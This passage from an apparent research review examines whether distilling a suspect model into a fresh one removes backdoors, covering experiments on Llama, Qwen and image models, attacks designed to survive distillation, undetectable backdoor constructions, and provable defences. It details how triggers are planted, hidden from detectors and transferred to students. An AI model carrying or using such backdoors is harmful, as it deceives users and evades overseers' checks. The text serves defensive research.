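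Distillation also worked much better against some backdoors than others. Han and colleagues tried three newer attacks, and distillation cut the success rates of two of them from 44% to 10% and from 77% to 11%, but the third fell only from 52% to 41%. Its designers had optimised the trigger together with the encoder's features, which Han and colleagues suggest entangles the backdoor with the features the encoder needs for ordinary images. In a follow-up, *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (2024), much of the same team concluded that the distillation study had not found a feasible way to make encoders secure while keeping their performance.

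### Six published backdoors in Llama 2

The most direct test on language models is a baseline experiment that De Muri and colleagues ran before designing their own attack. They took six Llama 2 models with backdoors devised by other researchers, five from the BackdoorLLM benchmark and one that its creators had posted on Hugging Face. All six backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The researchers used each model as the teacher for a clean copy of Llama 2 Chat 7B. The teacher answered instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities, with all of the student's weights trainable.

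De Muri and colleagues then gave teachers and students 300 harmful requests, 30 from each of ten categories, with and without the trigger. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a score of 5 counted as harmful. The table gives the share of harmful answers in each case.

| Backdoor | Trigger | Teacher, without | Teacher, with | Student, without | Student, with |
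|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | One rare word | 2.7% | 23.3% | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| MTBA | Any one of three strings | 5.0% | 10.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| CTBA | The same three strings together | 5.3% | 36.7% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Sleeper | A phrase stating the year | 4.7% | 21.0% | 3.7% | 5.7% |
| VPI | A phrase mentioning OpenAI | 3.3% | 19.3% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| RLHF-p | A word at the end of the request | 12.7% | 93.3% | 1.3% | 2.0% |

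With the trigger, every student gave harmful answers to fewer than 6% of requests. The trigger did not raise this rate for BadNets, MTBA or CTBA, and raised it by 0.7 to 3 percentage points for the other three attacks. Three points is nine requests out of 300, too few to tell a faint trace of the backdoor from noise. For comparison, De Muri and colleagues give a rate of about 1% for the original model without a trigger. A student distilled from a clean teacher and tested with the same triggers would be a better comparison.

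The RLHF-p pair suggests that the students stayed clean for some reason other than learning very little from their teachers. In that pair, the teacher scored 38% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 46% for the unmodified Llama 2. Its student started from a clean Llama 2 and also ended up at 38%, so it had taken on the teacher's poorer performance without the backdoor.

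A more serious problem is that five of the six backdoors were weak even in the teacher models. In the MTBA teacher, the trigger raised the rate of harmful answers by only about 5 percentage points. If half of that effect had passed to the student, it would have given about eight more harmful answers out of 300, which the test could easily have missed. The RLHF-p result partly eases this concern, because the trigger raised the teacher's rate by 81 points and the student's by less than one. But RLHF-p was the only strong backdoor tested, and it wasn't designed to survive distillation.

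The choice of hidden behaviour also made the test easier to pass. The student was a chat model that already refused nearly all harmful requests, and training it to answer Alpaca's mostly harmless instructions was unlikely to change that. The backdoor also affects the model's answer only when a request is harmful and contains the trigger. De Muri and colleagues found the trigger words in at most about 1% of Alpaca's instructions, and even there a teacher with this backdoor would have answered a harmless instruction normally. A backdoor like "tq", which makes the model refuse harmless requests, would have changed the teacher's answers whenever the trigger occurred. The result therefore carries over to refusal backdoors only if the trigger is missing from the prompts.

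### Abilities that a teacher only suppresses

De Muri and colleagues measured the students' behavior. A student could pass their test and still keep the underlying ability in a form that a little more training would restore. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, studied this possibility for unlearning, which means training a model to lose a particular ability. The usual unlearning methods mostly suppress the ability, and a few steps of fine-tuning restore it.

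In one set of experiments, the researchers trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, then tried to remove its ability in Korean. They also trained an "oracle", a model of the same design, on English alone. They then trained two student models to match the oracle's probabilities, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both came to match the oracle almost perfectly on both English and Korean text.

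Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The student that started from the bilingual model relearned the language quickly, while the one that started from random weights was about as slow as the oracle. They found the same pattern in an equivalent experiment that aimed to remove multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract. Two models can therefore give nearly identical answers and still differ in how quickly they relearn a removed ability, and here the difference came from their starting weights. This is good evidence for replacing a suspect model's weights instead of repairing them.

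No defender has an oracle, so the next experiment used a more realistic teacher, the bilingual model with its Korean suppressed by a standard unlearning method. Students with random starting weights relearned Korean much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model never trained on Korean. This held for all three unlearning methods that Lee and colleagues tried. The weakest result came in arithmetic, from a teacher that still answered 6.8% of multiplication and division problems correctly, compared with 1.3% for a better teacher.

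Lee and colleagues also tried starting points in between. They mixed the suppressed model's weights with random noise $N$, and then distilled the suppressed model into the damaged copy:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

Here $\beta$ sets the scale of the noise. As $\alpha$ rose towards 1, the value at which none of the old weights remain, the student became more resistant to relearning. For Korean, the relation was roughly linear. The hidden ability seems to weaken gradually as the student keeps less of the old network.

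A randomly initialised student, then, largely fails to acquire abilities that its teacher only suppresses. The same could plausibly hold for backdoors, but these experiments did not test that. The transfer data included Korean text, so the student was trained on many examples of the teacher failing at Korean. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot produce equivalent examples for a backdoor, because a backdoored teacher shows its hidden behaviour when the trigger appears. The defence therefore depends on the student learning nothing about the backdoor.

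### When ordinary inputs set off the backdoor

*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* gives the strictest version of the argument from rare triggers, which is that a backdoor transfers only if the trigger occurs naturally in the clean data. Even if a defender knows the transfer data is clean in the sense that nobody has added a trigger to it, the data may still contain something that resembles one.

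Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022) ran into this difficulty in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*. They too reasoned that clean images would not evoke the hidden behaviour. They made a student model by randomly resetting about a fifth of the suspect classifier's weights, then trained it to match the suspect classifier's probabilities. Training on 2,500 unlabelled images of the kind the classifier was built for reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 97.2% to 3.7%. When they trained on pictures of traffic signs instead, one backdoor still succeeded 84% of the time. Its trigger was a slight warping of the image, and Pang and colleagues suspect that the signs' simple shapes partly activated the backdoor.

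In another of their tests, adding more images from an unrelated collection made three backdoors stronger. All three had subtle triggers, and Pang and colleagues think some of the added images contained faint noise resembling those triggers. The weights the student kept could also explain some of what survived, so a fresh network might have given different results. Still, the tests show that the choice of clean images can determine whether the same procedure works.

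Language models can have the same problem. Some of the Qwen teachers that Sumit and colleagues trained to refuse on "tq" also refused requests that ended in other stray letters. If a defender's prompts included a few such typos, the teacher would refuse them and the student would train on the refusals. *DHBE* (2023) describes the extreme case, in which training forces the student to match the teacher on every possible input, so the student learns the backdoor too. An attacker who expects distillation can also deliberately exploit the overlap between triggers and the defender's prompts, as De Muri and colleagues later did.

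## The view that a backdoor can be made to survive regeneration

Most of the backdoors that distillation removed were not designed to survive it. They used rare triggers, which do not appear in clean transfer data. An attacker who expects distillation would choose a different kind of trigger, so these results are weak evidence about what such an attacker could do.

An attacker can easily expect a model to be distilled. Mansurov and colleagues point out that DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller Qwen and Llama models, and that the developers of Qwen3 and Gemma 3 also used distillation for their smaller models. People also tend to distil on the same few public datasets, and De Muri and colleagues argue that this lets an attacker anticipate the prompts. For example, an attacker could guess before publishing a model that a defender would regenerate it on Alpaca. In diverse double-compiling,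 the attacker would have to corrupt a compiler that the defender picks later and can keep secret.

### Early attacks on image classifiers

In *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2021) presented what they describe as the first backdoor designed to survive distillation. Across students with several different structures, its average success rate was 95.9% on handwritten digits, 94.8% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 90.2% on traffic signs. According to De Muri and colleagues, the attack assumed that the attacker knew the exact dataset the student would train on. That is a strong assumption when the defender can collect images privately.

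Wang and Zhao (2025) later tested this attack's triggers on classifiers that had no backdoor, in *BackWeak*. On CIFAR-10, these clean models put 85% to 97% of the triggered images in the attacker's chosen class, about as many as students of a backdoored teacher did. The trigger seems to have been a pattern that misleads image classifiers in general, so a student could respond to it without inheriting a backdoor from its teacher.

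On ImageNet-50, a harder dataset with 50 classes, the backdoor did pass from the teacher to its students. The trigger fooled the students at least 54% of the time, compared with about 1% for clean models. However, the backdoored teacher's accuracy had fallen from 74% to 27%, so few people would want to distil it.

Wang and Zhao were presenting a rival attack, and their results for it are better evidence that a backdoor can survive distillation. Their trigger caused clean classifiers to misclassify images less than 6% of the time. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded in 61% to nearly 100% of cases in students, depending on the student's structure and the form of distillation. On ImageNet-50, it succeeded in 70% to 81% of cases in students trained to match the teacher's probabilities. The teachers lost less than three percentage points of accuracy. The attacker's data and the student's training data were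 separate halves of the same image collection, so the attacker knew what kind of images the student would be trained on but not the specific images.

Other work on images reports students at least as vulnerable as their teachers. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *INK*, used a trigger based on natural image features and found similar or higher success rates in students than in the teacher, while four ordinary backdoors mostly failed to transfer. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Taught Well Learned Ill*, describe a backdoor that stays dormant in the teacher and activates only in the student, even when the transfer data is clean. Testing the teacher would then miss the backdoor, and regeneration would activate it. Wang and Zhao suspect that this trigger, too, misleads classifiers in general and that the teacher had merely learned to ignore it. If they are right, the student is vulnerable because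 it did not learn to ignore the trigger, not because it inherited a backdoor.

### A transferable backdoor in language models

De Muri and colleagues extended the idea to language models that generate free text. When an ordinary prompt partly resembles the trigger, the backdoored teacher gives the hidden behaviour a slightly higher probability, even though its written answer usually looks normal. Over many such prompts, the student learns to connect the trigger with the hidden behaviour, and it can show that behaviour when the whole trigger appears.

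In the main experiments, the teacher's base model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the student was the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which learned to match the teacher's probabilities. De Muri and colleagues tried two hidden behaviours, complying with harmful requests and answering in French. Answering in French is harmless, but it is a demanding test of transfer because the transfer data is mostly English. The table gives the share of requests that produced the hidden behaviour when the attacker had planned only for Alpaca.

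| Model | Harmful, without trigger | Harmful, with trigger | French, without trigger | French, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 3.1% | 99.0% | 4.4% | 92.1% |
| Student distilled on Alpaca, as planned | 1.9% | 23.9% | 1.9% | 62.8% |
| Student distilled on ShareGPT (conversations with ChatGPT) | 2.2% | 7.8% | 3.5% | 13.4% |
| Student distilled on CodeAlpaca (programming) | 2.3% | 8.9% | 1.9% | 50.2% |
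| Student distilled on OpenMathInstruct-2 (mathematics) | 15.8% | 24.0% | 0.2% | 10.6% |

The trigger had some effect in every student, including those distilled on a dataset the attacker had not anticipated. De Muri and colleagues think this is because the datasets are all in English and share many words. But when the attacker guessed the dataset wrong, the effect on harmful answers was modest. After distillation on ShareGPT or CodeAlpaca, students of an unmodified teacher gave harmful answers to 9% of requests without any trigger, and the backdoored teacher's students did so no more often even with the trigger.

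An attacker can also plan for several datasets at once. When the attacker planned for Alpaca, ShareGPT and CodeAlpaca together, a student distilled on ShareGPT gave harmful answers to 59.9% of requests with the trigger and 6.4% of those without it, in line with the paper's headline figure of about 60%. But planning for several datasets weakened the backdoor in other students. The harmful rate with the trigger fell from 23.9% to 16.9% in the student distilled on Alpaca, and the rate of French answers fell from 10.6% to zero in the student distilled on mathematics.

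The researchers then repeated the Alpaca experiment with other model families. This table gives the results for the students.

| Teacher and student | Harmful, without trigger | Harmful, with trigger | French, without trigger | French, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 45.3% | 63.3% | 1.7% | 49.7% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 5.1% | 25.3% | 1.9% | 62.8% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 21.1% | 20.7% | 3.3% | 68.6% |

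The French backdoor transferred clearly in all three pairs, but the harmful one transferred clearly only from Llama 2 to Llama 2. The Mistral student became less safe in general but did not respond to the trigger, and the Qwen student misbehaved almost half the time even without the trigger. The claim that the attack works across four model families therefore rests mainly on the French results.

The Llama 2 pair is the most directly comparable to the six published backdoors from the baseline test, because both tests used the same student and prompts. The backdoor designed for distillation reached 25.3% in the student, while none of those six exceeded 5.7%.

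In Alpaca, 128 of the 52,000 instructions happen to contain the whole trigger, so the students could have learned the backdoor from those. But De Muri and colleagues also report strong transfer with ShareGPT and CodeAlpaca, where the planned triggers never occur complete. They also removed from Alpaca every instruction that even partly resembled the trigger, then gradually put these instructions back. The student's response to the trigger grew, and most of the growth came from instructions that only partly resembled it.

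The student's training settings also matter. With the same teacher and prompts, the rate of harmful responses when the trigger was present ranged from 11% to 79% depending on these settings. The 79% result came from a high learning rate, which also cut the student's MMLU score from 60% to 38%.

Mansurov and colleagues tested the same general kind of trigger, with refusal as the hidden behaviour, as in the "tq" example. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities on ordinary prompts refused triggered prompts at rates of 19% to 85.5%, while students trained only on the teacher's text almost never refused them. This is useful confirmation from another group.

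### Watermarks that survive copying

Some people have legitimate reasons to want hidden responses to survive distillation. A company that sells access to a model may worry that a customer will train a copy on its answers. To help prove copying, the company can train its model to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs and later check whether a suspected copy gives them too. Such a watermark is technically a backdoor, and the copying, known as model extraction, is distillation without the owner's consent.

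Plain watermarks tend to be lost. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, show why with a tiny network. It receives two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and should answer 1 if their sum is more than 1, and otherwise 0. As a watermark, the owner also wants the answer 1 whenever $x_2=-1$, which no ordinary input contains. Write $R(z)$ for the larger of $z$ and 0. The following score does both jobs if the network answers 1 whenever the score is positive:

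$$s=R(x_1)+2R(x_2)-R(x_2+2)+1$$

On ordinary inputs this simplifies to $x_1+x_2-1$, as the task requires. At $x_2=-1$ it equals $x_1$, which is positive, so the watermark works. A copy trained on the network's answers to ordinary inputs learned the score

$$s'=0.96\,R(x_1)+1.08\,R(x_2)-1$$

This is nearly the same function on ordinary inputs, but at $x_2=-1$ it is at most $-0.04$, so the copy outputs 0. The watermark is lost even though the unit that encoded it, $R(x_2+2)$, also contributed to the ordinary task.

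Recent work finds the same result in larger models. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) reports that plain trigger watermarks failed in every extracted copy, including copies of conventional neural networks. The copies, trained only on the original's predicted labels, responded to the triggers at chance level.

Jia and colleagues instead trained the network to represent watermarked and ordinary inputs in similar ways, so that anyone copying its ordinary behaviour tends to copy the watermark too. They measured success as the rate at which the copy gives the secret answer to watermarked inputs, minus the rate at which an unmarked model does. Over six combinations of dataset and network, these "entangled" watermarks averaged 38.4%, against 5.8% for plain ones. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.81 percentage points.

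The results behind these averages vary widely. On handwritten digits, the plain watermark fell from almost 100% in the original to 0.3% in the copy, while the entangled one fell only to 66%. On CIFAR-10, the entangled watermark reached 26% in the original and 19% in the copy. Even at 19%, an owner can establish ownership with 95% confidence from fewer than 100 queries. But a backdoor that worked 19% of the time would be rather unreliable for most attackers, so a watermark can survive copying even when a useful attack would not.

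Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T2S*, developed the idea further by simulating the copying while training the watermark and adjusting the original model according to how well the simulated copy retains it. They report much higher detection rates in copies than those of an earlier method that also simulated copying but adjusted the triggers instead of the model.

In *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark*, Karim, Feigl and colleagues (2026) put a secret statistical pattern into a model's outputs on ordinary images, without using triggers. This lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. In their main experiments, they detected the pattern in every student that imitated the marked output, and they also found it in 39 of 40 students with other structures. This is strong evidence that a student can learn something hidden in ordinary outputs. But the pattern is always present and harmless, so it is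 easier to copy than a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger.

### What survival costs the attacker

Distillation usually weakens even a backdoor designed to survive it. In De Muri and colleagues' main experiment, the teacher gave harmful answers to 99% of triggered requests, and its student gave them to 24% when the attacker had guessed the dataset correctly. Some of the attacks on image models lost very little effectiveness, but none of the language model backdoors that De Muri and colleagues tested survived as well.

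The attacker also has to anticipate something about the transfer data. Keeping the prompts private, like keeping a compiler secret, would probably help the defender. But the French backdoor designed for Alpaca still worked half the time in a student distilled on programming tasks, so using prompts that differ from those the attacker expected does not guarantee removal. De Muri and colleagues leave open whether an attacker who knows nothing about the data could succeed.

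A trigger that overlaps with ordinary inputs may also be easier to notice, because the teacher can show the hidden behaviour even when the trigger is absent. The unmodified Llama 3 teacher answered 0.2% of ordinary requests in French, the backdoored one answered 4.4%, and a version planned for both Alpaca and ShareGPT answered 12.3%. If the 4.4% rate held for Alpaca's instructions, the transfer data would contain more than 2,000 French answers, and a defender who read a hundred answers at random would probably find a few in French.

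The harmful backdoor was harder to detect. Without the trigger, the Llama 3 teacher with this backdoor gave harmful answers to only 3.1% of the test requests, compared with 10% for the unmodified model, so the teacher would have looked safer in a routine safety test. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 55% to 46%. A defender would need the unmodified model's score to notice this, and the teachers with the French backdoor showed no such fall. The students are sometimes easier to catch. One Qwen student gave harmful answers to 45% of requests without the trigger, which any safety test would have revealed.

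Jia and colleagues measured detection more directly, with mixed results. Neural Cleanse, a detection tool, checks whether unusually small changes to images can push them into a particular class, and it flags any model that scores above 2. The model with the plain watermark scored 8.84 and the one with the entangled watermark scored 1.24, so entangling hid the watermark from this tool. Filters that look for unusual activity inside the network caught 93% to nearly 100% of the watermarked inputs, but they also rejected so many ordinary inputs that accuracy fell by 7 to 8.6 points.

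They also tried to remove the watermark during copying, by training the copy to separate watermarked inputs from ordinary ones. The copier knew everything about the method, including the trigger, except which two classes the watermark connected. On images of clothing, guessing the classes wrongly cut the watermark's success from 49% to 23%, and guessing them correctly cut it to 6%. A defender regenerating a suspect model would know neither the classes nor the trigger.

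## The view that removal can be proved for simple functions but not in general

The results so far come from experiments, which can show that one backdoor survived one procedure but cannot rule out a cleverer attacker or a better defence. Theoretical computer scientists have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some backdoors are undetectable by any practical test. A defender would have to remove such a backdoor without finding it, and there are proofs that this works for functions with enough simple structure.

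### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants a way to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount. How well the company can hide this backdoor depends on what the bank can examine.

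In the black-box version, the bank can only give the classifier inputs and read its answers. The company uses a digital signature scheme, which has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature on a new message in a reasonable amount of time. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier that treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's answer. Otherwise the classifier works as before.

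This backdoor can be added to any classifier. Without the secret key, nobody can find an input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. Reading the weights does not help find one, although a careful reader might notice that they contain a signature checker.

This backdoor is an easy case for regeneration. On any input the defender can find, the teacher answers exactly as the honest classifier would, so the transfer data are the same as if the honest classifier had produced them. The argument from rare triggers therefore holds without its usual weakness, which is that a backdoor may slightly shift the teacher's ordinary outputs. The backdoor could reach the student only if the attacker supplied some of the prompts.

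Repairing the suspect model can be much harder. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer and a moderate increase in size, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent (the usual training method) leaves its weights unchanged. Fine-tuning such a network therefore has no effect, however long it continues. A student that copies only the network's outputs does not inherit this protection.

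In the white-box version, the bank also sees all the weights and the training data. The guarantee here covers only certain simple networks. One of them, based on a method called random Fourier features, computes

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\right)$$

The training program draws the vectors $g_i$ and the numbers $b_i$ at random at the start, then trains only the output weights $w_i$. A dishonest company draws the $g_i$ from a distribution that looks like the usual bell curve but has a secret vector $k$ built into it, so that $g_i\cdot k$ is always close to a half-integer such as 0.5 or 3.5. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, plus a whole number of turns, which reverses the sign of every term in the sum and therefore reverses the answer.

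Any efficient method of telling these networks from honestly trained ones would also solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. The company can follow the prescribed training procedure on the bank's own data and tamper only with the random numbers. Retraining with fresh random numbers would give different weights whether or not the company had cheated, so a bit-for-bit comparison like Wheeler's could not show whether it had. One weakness of the backdoor is that anyone who sees an input both with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get the key.

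Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this backdoor with two standard Python libraries for numerical work. Their backdoored classifier was right 68.8% of the time, and a clean one 68.4%. Adding the real key changed the backdoored classifier's answer on 86.9% of inputs at first, and on at least 99.8% after they changed one setting. A random fake key changed about half of its answers. Six statistical comparisons of backdoored and clean models showed no significant difference.

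Those comparisons were not very thorough, however. To check them, Collins and colleagues compared two clean models and again found no difference. This suggests that the tests do not raise false alarms, but it is not evidence that they would catch a backdoor. The inputs had at most 128 numbers each, and nobody has shown that the lattice problem is hard at that size. The implementation is therefore weak evidence about how hard this backdoor is to detect, though it is good evidence that the backdoor is easy to build.

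A network with one untrained layer is very different from the models that people download. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the white-box guarantee to more realistic models: pretrained image classifiers, including Vision Transformers. They hide a faint pattern in the weights of the final layers under random noise. They prove that distinguishing the resulting classifier from the same classifier with only noise added is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a pattern that affects only a few coordinates of noisy data. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor succeeded between 93.5% and 99.6% of the time, and three existing detectors did little better than guessing. The classifiers lost between 1.5 and 8.5 points of accuracy, which a defender who knew the original's accuracy might notice.

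Both groups conclude that defenders need ways to neutralise backdoors without detecting them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers. This defeats a trigger that changes the input by much less than the noise does, but an attacker who knows the amount of noise can choose a larger trigger.

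### A game about one suspicious input

Undetectable backdoors rule out any general test of a model by itself. Christiano and colleagues therefore give the defender an easier job: judging a single input when it arrives, and flagging it if it sets off a backdoor. They describe this as a game, played with some class $\mathcal F$ of functions that output 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses the distribution $\mathcal D$ of inputs and an honest function $f$ from the class.
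2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal D$.
3. The attacker, now knowing $x^*$, chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the class. It must disagree with $f$ on $x^*$, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$. The defender has to work out which.

The defender can inspect the whole function and draw as many random inputs as they like, but can get labels only from the suspect function. A class of functions is defendable if some strategy wins with high probability against every attacker, whereas guessing wins half the time.

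The trigger must be chosen at random. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all the others. If the attacker could see $x^*$ before choosing $f$, they could choose the $f$ that outputs 1 on $x^*$, and an $f^*$ that outputs 1 on some other random input. The defender could then only guess which function they had received, because the attacker would have removed the special case at $x^*$ instead of adding one, and either function would output 0 on the input the defender was given.

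Real attackers choose their own triggers, of course, which the game does not allow.

### Relearning the function and taking a vote

How well the defender can do depends on the class's VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class shatters. A class shatters a set if, for every way of labelling its inputs with 0s and 1s, some function in the class produces those labels. For example, the class of functions that output 1 for every number above some threshold and 0 for the rest has VC dimension 1. It can give any single number either label, but with two different numbers, no threshold gives 1 to the smaller and 0 to the larger.

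In a class with a low VC dimension, the labels of some inputs can be predicted well from the labels of others, so an altered label tends to be inconsistent with the rest. On a shattered set, any one label is unconstrained by all the others, so an attacker can change it and still have a function from the class.

The defence uses this. Let $f'$ and $x'$ be the function and input the defender receives, and let $d$ be the VC dimension.

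1. Draw $m-1$ random inputs and label them with $f'$.
2. Use these examples to predict the label of $x'$. A method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth does this with an error rate of at most $d/m$ on random inputs.
3. Repeat with fresh examples until there are $r$ predictions.
4. Flag $x'$ if more than half of the predictions differ from $f'(x')$.

Each round is a small distillation in which the defender relearns the function from the suspect's answers. The defender uses the relearned functions only to check the suspect's answer on $x'$.

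More examples make the predictions more accurate, but also make it more likely that one of the examples is an input on which $f$ and $f^*$ disagree. Such an example has the wrong label and could mislead the predictor. Christiano and colleagues set $m$ just above $1/(5\varepsilon)$, which limits the chance of a misleading example to one in five per round.

The proof treats the two outcomes of the coin toss separately. Suppose the defender received the honest $f$. On average, at most a fraction $d/m$ of the predictions are wrong. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity reaches $k$ times its average with probability at most $1/k$, so the probability that more than half of the predictions are wrong is at most $2d/m$.

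Suppose the defender received $f^*$ and $x^*$. The defence fails only if at least half of the predictions differ from the honest answer $f(x^*)$. In that case, either at least a quarter of the rounds contained a misleading example, or at least a quarter went wrong because they had too few examples.

- Misleading examples occur in at most a fifth of rounds on average, and the rounds are independent. The chance that they occur in a quarter of them is at most $e^{-r/200}$, by a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality.
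- The predictor's own errors reach a quarter with probability at most $4d/m$, again by Markov's inequality.

Averaging over the coin toss gives

$$\Pr[\text{failure}]\leq\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{2d}{m}+\tfrac{4d}{m}+e^{-r/200}\right)=\frac{3d}{m}+\tfrac12e^{-r/200}$$

The proof relies on the trigger being random to get the $4d/m$ term. The predictor's error rate is an average over inputs, and an attacker who could choose the trigger would look for one of the few inputs that the predictor gets wrong.

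For a class with VC dimension 10 and a disagreement rate of one in a million, $m$ is about 200,000 and $3d/m$ is 0.00015. With 3,000 rounds, the other term is below one in a million. The defender therefore misjudges at most about 15 inputs in 100,000, but must relearn the function 3,000 times, using a total of 600 million examples.

If the VC dimension is a million instead, $3d/m$ comes to 15. As a bound on a probability, this is empty. A cleverer defence would not help either, because Christiano and colleagues also prove that, against any defence, some attacker can hold the defender's chance of winning to

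$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\tfrac12(d-1)\varepsilon\right)$$

When $d$ is a million and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, this is almost exactly one half. The failure rate in this class would return to 0.00015 only if the backdoored function disagreed with the honest one on at most about one input in 100 billion.

Christiano and colleagues also describe a defence that does not use relearning. It picks a function at random from the neighbourhood of the suspect function, favouring those that disagree with it least, and compares the two functions' answers on $x'$. The guarantee is only slightly weaker, and the defence needs one draw instead of thousands of rounds. They think it might take less computation to approximate for a real network, for instance by adding random noise to the network's weights, but they did not test this.

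### Faster defences, and functions that defeat every defence

The prediction method in the proof takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the input, so no one could run it on a large problem. A more practical question is what a defender can do in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

A class of functions is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, closely approximate any function in it from random labelled examples. The defender can then use this algorithm in place of the slow prediction method. Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable, as long as the disagreement rate is small enough.

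The reverse does not hold. A counterexample is a large collection of functions whose outputs are like coin tosses, where each function's description may also list one input as an exception. Nobody can learn such a function from examples, but a defender can read the description and check whether $x'$ is the exception.

Decision trees are a more natural case. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time and follows branches until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached by testing $k$ different bits receives a fraction $2^{-k}$ of them. For trees with at most $s$ leaves and a permitted failure rate $\delta$, the defence flags $x'$ if its leaf receives at most a fraction $\delta/s$ of inputs.

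This rarely flags an honest input, because the tree has at most $s$ leaves, so the rare leaves together receive at most a fraction $\delta$ of inputs. To see why it catches a trigger, suppose $x^*$ reaches a leaf after $a$ questions in the honest tree and after $b$ questions in the backdoored tree. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves, which is at least a fraction $2^{-(a+b)}$ of inputs. If the disagreement rate is below $(\delta/s)^2$, at least one of the leaves must be rare. Because $x^*$ was chosen at random, its leaf in the honest tree is seldom rare, so the rare leaf is usually in the backdoored tree.

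For a tree with 1,000 leaves and a failure rate of 1%, the defender would flag any input that reaches its leaf after 17 or more questions. The disagreement rate would have to be below one in 10 billion. The check takes no longer than running the tree once, which is far faster than relearning. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence "mechanistic" because it is based on how the function arrived at its answer.

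The paper proves that no efficient defence exists for circuits in general. A circuit here is any network of simple logical operations whose size is polynomial in the length of the input. The proof assumes that secure obfuscation is possible, meaning that a circuit can be scrambled so that nobody can tell which of two circuits with the same behaviour it came from. It also assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

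The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look like random bits to anyone without its key, and releases an obfuscated version as $f$. To make $f^*$, the attacker uses a "punctured" key, which gives the right output everywhere except on $x^*$, hard-codes the wrong output for $x^*$, and obfuscates the result. The obfuscation hides that there is an exception, and the punctured key contains no usable information about the right output for $x^*$, so the defender cannot tell whether the output they see is right. No polynomial-time defence does noticeably better than guessing, even though the two functions differ on just one input.

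Regeneration would fail in a different way here, because a student could not learn a pseudorandom function from examples. The student would not inherit the backdoor, but it would also get ordinary inputs wrong, so it would be useless.

### A cleaned model that owes nothing to the attacker's choices

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, aim instead to produce a clean replacement without checking whether the original model had a backdoor. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

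Many functions may perform a task equally well on average, and an attacker who plants a backdoor chooses one of them for its behaviour on a few particular inputs. Cleaning is meant to make this choice irrelevant. The cleaning procedure may query the suspect model and use examples with trusted labels, and its output can depend on chance. The procedure is secure if every sufficiently accurate suspect, honest or not, leads to almost the same distribution of cleaned models. The cleaned model must also be accurate.

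None of this requires the defender to trust the suspect model. The model's accuracy matters, but the defender can measure it on a fairly small number of trusted examples. The only security assumption is that the task's true labels come close to following a rule of some known, simple kind.

The procedure must also use fewer resources than learning the task from scratch, because otherwise a defender with enough trusted examples could discard the suspect model and train a new one on them.

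#### An example with twenty bits

The strongest result is for functions of $n$ bits, each written as $+1$ or $-1$. Any such function is a weighted sum of products of bits:

$$f(x)=\sum_S \hat f(S)\prod_{i\in S}x_i$$

Here $S$ ranges over all sets of positions, and the weight $\hat f(S)$, called a Fourier coefficient, is the average over all inputs of $f(x)$ times the product of the bits in $S$. The result covers tasks where every coefficient is either zero or at least some size $\tau$, with all inputs equally likely. The cleaning has two steps:

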